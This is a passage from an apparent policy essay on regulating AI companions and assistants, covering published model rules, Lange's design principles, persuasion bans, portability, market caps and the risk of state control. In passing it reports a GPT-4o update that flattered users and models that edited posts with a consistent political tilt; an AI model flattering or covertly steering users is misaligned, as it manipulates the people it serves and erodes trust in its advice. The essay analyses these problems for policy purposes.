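OpenAI and Anthropic publish rules for their models' behaviour that address influence more directly than most of these laws do. OpenAI's Model Spec prohibits its assistant from steering users in pursuit of "an agenda of its own". Steering can include selective emphasis and the omission of viewpoints, so an assistant could break the rule without saying anything false. The Model Spec also prohibits using OpenAI's models for large-scale manipulation.

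Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, notes that every copy of a Claude model has the same weights, the numbers that determine its replies, so the copies make similar choices and "consistent mistakes compound". It tells Claude to be wary of promoting its own views, to encourage independent thinking and, by default, not to volunteer opinions on contested political questions. It also tells Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately.

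These rules are sensible, but OpenAI and Anthropic can each rewrite their own without permission from users or a regulator. Businesses that build products on the companies' models can also change some of the defaults, for instance by asking for one-sided arguments for debate practice.

A provider can also break its own rules by accident. OpenAI's rules already discouraged flattery when the company released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users. A model trained to be even-handed might still edit people's posts with a consistent tilt, as several did in the study by Tsirtsis and colleagues.

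The published rules could still have some legal force. Consumer protection law generally bars companies from misleading customers, so a state might argue that a provider deceived people by promising an assistant with no agenda and then giving it one. Levy reports that eight states sued OpenAI under such laws in October 2026, alleging that it had hurt children and deceived adults. That case is not about political influence, but it could show how far these laws reach.

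### Promises an AI companion can keep

Lange proposes three design principles to compensate for the provider's power to revise its companion. The first, which he calls commitment calibration, is that a provider should not let its companion make commitments the provider is unwilling to honour. If the companion says "I'll always be here for you", the provider should either be willing to keep that promise or design the companion not to make it.

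Backing the promise financially could be expensive. A reserve to cover a year of Character.AI's recent losses would have been about $100 million, four times the cash price of the platform. A bare service for existing users might have cost less. Most companies would presumably drop the promise, which would cost them little, but some users would lose a promise that comforts them.

The best objection to a ban on explicit promises is that a companion can imply a commitment without stating one. If it remembers a user's job interview and asks about it the next day, the user will expect it to be there next week, and the ban would not change that. A rule that removed only the most extravagant declarations could also make some companions more appealing, because attachment peaked at moderate warmth in the trial by Kirk and colleagues.

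### Loyalty and conflicts of interest

Lange's second principle would separate a provider's commercial interests from its power over the companion, much as financial rules stop advisers from acting on conflicts of interest. He suggests independent review and mandatory advance notice of updates that affect established relationships, and restrictions on making money from what users confide.

The last of these would be costly for an industry in which few people pay. Rijo reports that fewer than 5% of companion app users subscribe. If 5% paid Character.AI's monthly price of $9.99, the average revenue would be

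0.05 × $9.99 ≈ $0.50 per user per month

A company that couldn't earn more from advertising might charge everyone or close, and poorer users would lose access first. But the restriction need not cover all advertising. The law could stop a company from using a user's confession about debt to choose an advert, while still letting it show everyone the same advert beside the conversation.

Independent review could also delay urgent repairs. A month's required notice would have kept OpenAI from withdrawing GPT-4o's flattering update within days. The rule would need an exception for emergencies, but a provider could then describe an unpopular change as an emergency. A reviewer could examine changes made under the exception after they take effect.

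A broader approach would give providers a duty of loyalty like a doctor's or lawyer's. In 2016 the legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed treating companies that collect sensitive data as "information fiduciaries", which may not use the data against the people who entrusted it to them. Lange thinks the case is stronger for AI companions because their providers help create the user's vulnerability through the product's design, whereas a patient is usually ill before she meets the doctor.

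Such a duty would clearly forbid a companion from recommending a bad loan because a bank had paid for the recommendation. It is less clear whether the duty would forbid flattery. A user who wants praise every evening may be worse off for getting it, and a court would have to decide whether loyalty means serving her wishes or her interests. Lina Khan and David Pozen criticized Balkin's proposal on other grounds in 2019, arguing that a company whose business depends on exploiting users' attention and data cannot easily be loyal to both its users and its shareholders. They also argued that the proposal could distract from reducing the companies' power.

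A duty of loyalty is a weak limit on concentrated influence mainly because it is owed to each user separately. A doctor who sincerely gives all her patients the same mistaken advice is still loyal to each of them. An assistant could likewise serve each user as well as it knew how and still shift the opinions of a whole country.

### Bans on paid or political persuasion

A ban on persuasion would act on the third and fourth premises more directly. The simplest version would forbid paid recommendations in conversations with AI companions. This would cost providers some revenue, but it would be fairly easy to define because money changes hands. According to Rijo, companies already place adverts inside chatbot conversations, though the research firm EMARKETER expects more than 80% of American spending on AI advertising in 2026 to go to adverts beside AI content.

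Political persuasion is much harder to define. If a user asks her AI companion what a proposed rent control law would do, an accurate answer might change her vote. Hackenburg and colleagues found that facts and evidence were among the most persuasive things an AI could offer. A companion that refused to discuss the subject would protect her from influence but leave her less informed, and she may have nobody else to ask.

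A narrower ban could prohibit a provider, or anyone paying it, from instructing a companion to favour a candidate or a side in a referendum unless the user could see the instruction. People could still ask political questions, and a party could still run a chatbot that openly argued for its policies. The unauthorised edit to Grok's prompt would have broken this ban if the ban had also covered other political topics. An unintended bias from training would not break it, because nobody gave an instruction.

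In the United States, a ban on political content would face a First Amendment challenge. Courts protect political speech more strongly than advertising, and they are suspicious of laws that restrict speech on a particular subject. They have not settled how far this protection extends to AI output. In a lawsuit over the suicide of a 14-year-old Character.AI user, a federal judge wrote in May 2025 that she was not prepared, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech. Even if courts ruled that it is not, users could argue that they have a right to receive political information. A requirement to disclose a model's instructions would probably survive more easily than a ban on the content.

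### Notice, opt-out and portability

Lange calls his third principle continuity assurance. Under it, a provider that cannot guarantee the continuity its product implies should give users advance notice of changes to a companion's personality and time to opt out. It should also let them take their conversation history elsewhere and help them when a service closes.

Giving users notice of a change takes little effort. China already requires notice when a provider shuts down a service, and OpenAI gave two weeks' notice before it retired GPT-4o. Letting users opt out of an update is harder because the provider has to keep old versions running. If a company updated its model every month and let users keep an old one for six months, it could have seven versions in use at once and would have to fix any security problem in all of them.

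The old version may also be more harmful than the new one, as OpenAI suggested GPT-4o was. A rule could let providers withdraw a dangerous version at once, as long as they explained why and an outsider could check the explanation.

If a provider tried to redirect its companions shortly before an election, an opt-out would also prevent it from immediately reaching users who had kept the old version. Lange does not discuss this benefit, which exists only if the rule also covers the system prompt.

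Portability would make leaving easier. Suppose a woman values her changed companion at 60 points and a rival at 80, but the trouble and loss of moving would subtract 30. She stays, because moving would leave her with 50. If she could transfer her conversations, saved notes and the companion's description with one click, moving might subtract only 15. She would then leave, because moving would give her 65. A provider that knew this would have less freedom to make the companion worse.

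The copy would still be imperfect, as Lee and colleagues' interviewees found when they moved companions by hand. A transfer also gives a second company the user's secrets and those of the relatives and friends she has talked about. But portability is worth having because it weakens one company's hold on a user without requiring anyone to decide what an AI may say.

### Caps on market share and local systems

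A government could also limit the size of providers. Suppose a 30% cap changed the shares of the four apps in the earlier example from 60%, 20%, 10% and 10% to 30%, 30%, 20% and 20%. The concentration index would fall from 0.42 to

0.3² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.26

That is equivalent to about 3.8 equal suppliers instead of 2.4. But if the tilts of each pair of models had a correlation of 0.5, the adjusted index would fall only from 0.71 to 0.63, which is equivalent to 1.6 equal suppliers instead of 1.4. Breaking up the market would achieve little unless the new competitors used models that differed from one another.

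The cap would also require the largest app to halve its share. Its provider would have to end relationships, ration conversations or turn new users away, and the people affected might be deeply attached. A cap on mergers would do less harm, since keeping two companies separate would not take away anyone's companion.

A more radical change would be to replace a few central systems with many local ones run by users, towns or associations. A provider could not change a companion that its user fully controlled. Using a theoretical model, Acemoglu and colleagues also found advantages in local systems.

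Running a capable model locally takes expensive hardware or technical skill, so most people would probably still prefer a company's app. If most local systems started from one freely available model, they would share its biases unless their owners trained them differently, and some owners would train them to be more extreme.

The most serious objection to people running their own companion models is safety. California's law places its duties on whoever makes a companion platform available to users. When someone runs a model alone at home, there may be no company to maintain a crisis protocol or notice that a teenager is using it. Users would be protected from a provider's political instructions, but they would also lose access to this help.

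### What a limit could cost users

Every limit on attachment takes something from people who value their companions. In research by Guingrich and Graziano that Lange cites, users of companion chatbots described positive effects on their social health, while non-users expected negative ones. Users may be biased towards a product they chose, and non-users may be guessing. Still, the difference suggests that legislators who have never used an AI companion might underestimate what a ban would take away.

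If the GUARD Act became law and every company had to bar minors on the same date, as Character.AI did on its own, many teenagers could lose a companion at once. Legislators could reduce the harm by first closing the services to minors who are new users, and giving those who already use them time and support to stop.

Adults have a stronger claim to decide for themselves. A woman who knows that her companion is software and enjoys its affection may reasonably resent a law that makes it less affectionate. That is a good reason for rules on adults' companions to address hidden instructions and conflicts of interest before restricting affection.

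### The risk of giving the state the same power

A regulator that can tell providers what their systems may say gains some of the influence it set out to limit. China's measures, for example, forbid providers to control users' psychology, but they also forbid companions to generate content that violates "socialist core values" or promotes "historical nihilism", a term for accounts of history that the Communist Party rejects. Training data must also comply with socialist core values. Competing companies must therefore keep their companions within the same political limits, which could make the companions' influence more alike than if each company set its own limits.

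Officials in a democracy would normally have less freedom, because courts, elections and a free press can check them. But vague rules would still leave them discretion. An attorney general who decides what counts as flattery could pursue a chatbot that praises one politician and ignore another that praises his opponent. If a rule required systems to treat political sides equally, someone would have to choose among competing definitions of neutrality.

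Rules about notice, exit and portability carry less of this risk because officials can enforce them without judging opinions, for example by checking whether a company announced an update or let a user copy her chats. But a provider could obey all of these rules and still push its users in the same direction.

Legislators could extend the Digital Services Act's duties to large companion and assistant services, and require providers to measure shifts in users' political opinions and publish the results. This would take large experiments, which providers would have to pay for and users would have to agree to join. Publication alone would let rivals, journalists and voters respond without an official deciding which opinions are acceptable. But the Act also requires companies to reduce the risks they find. To enforce that requirement, the European Commission would have to decide which shifts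 in opinion were harmful and which came from people learning something true.
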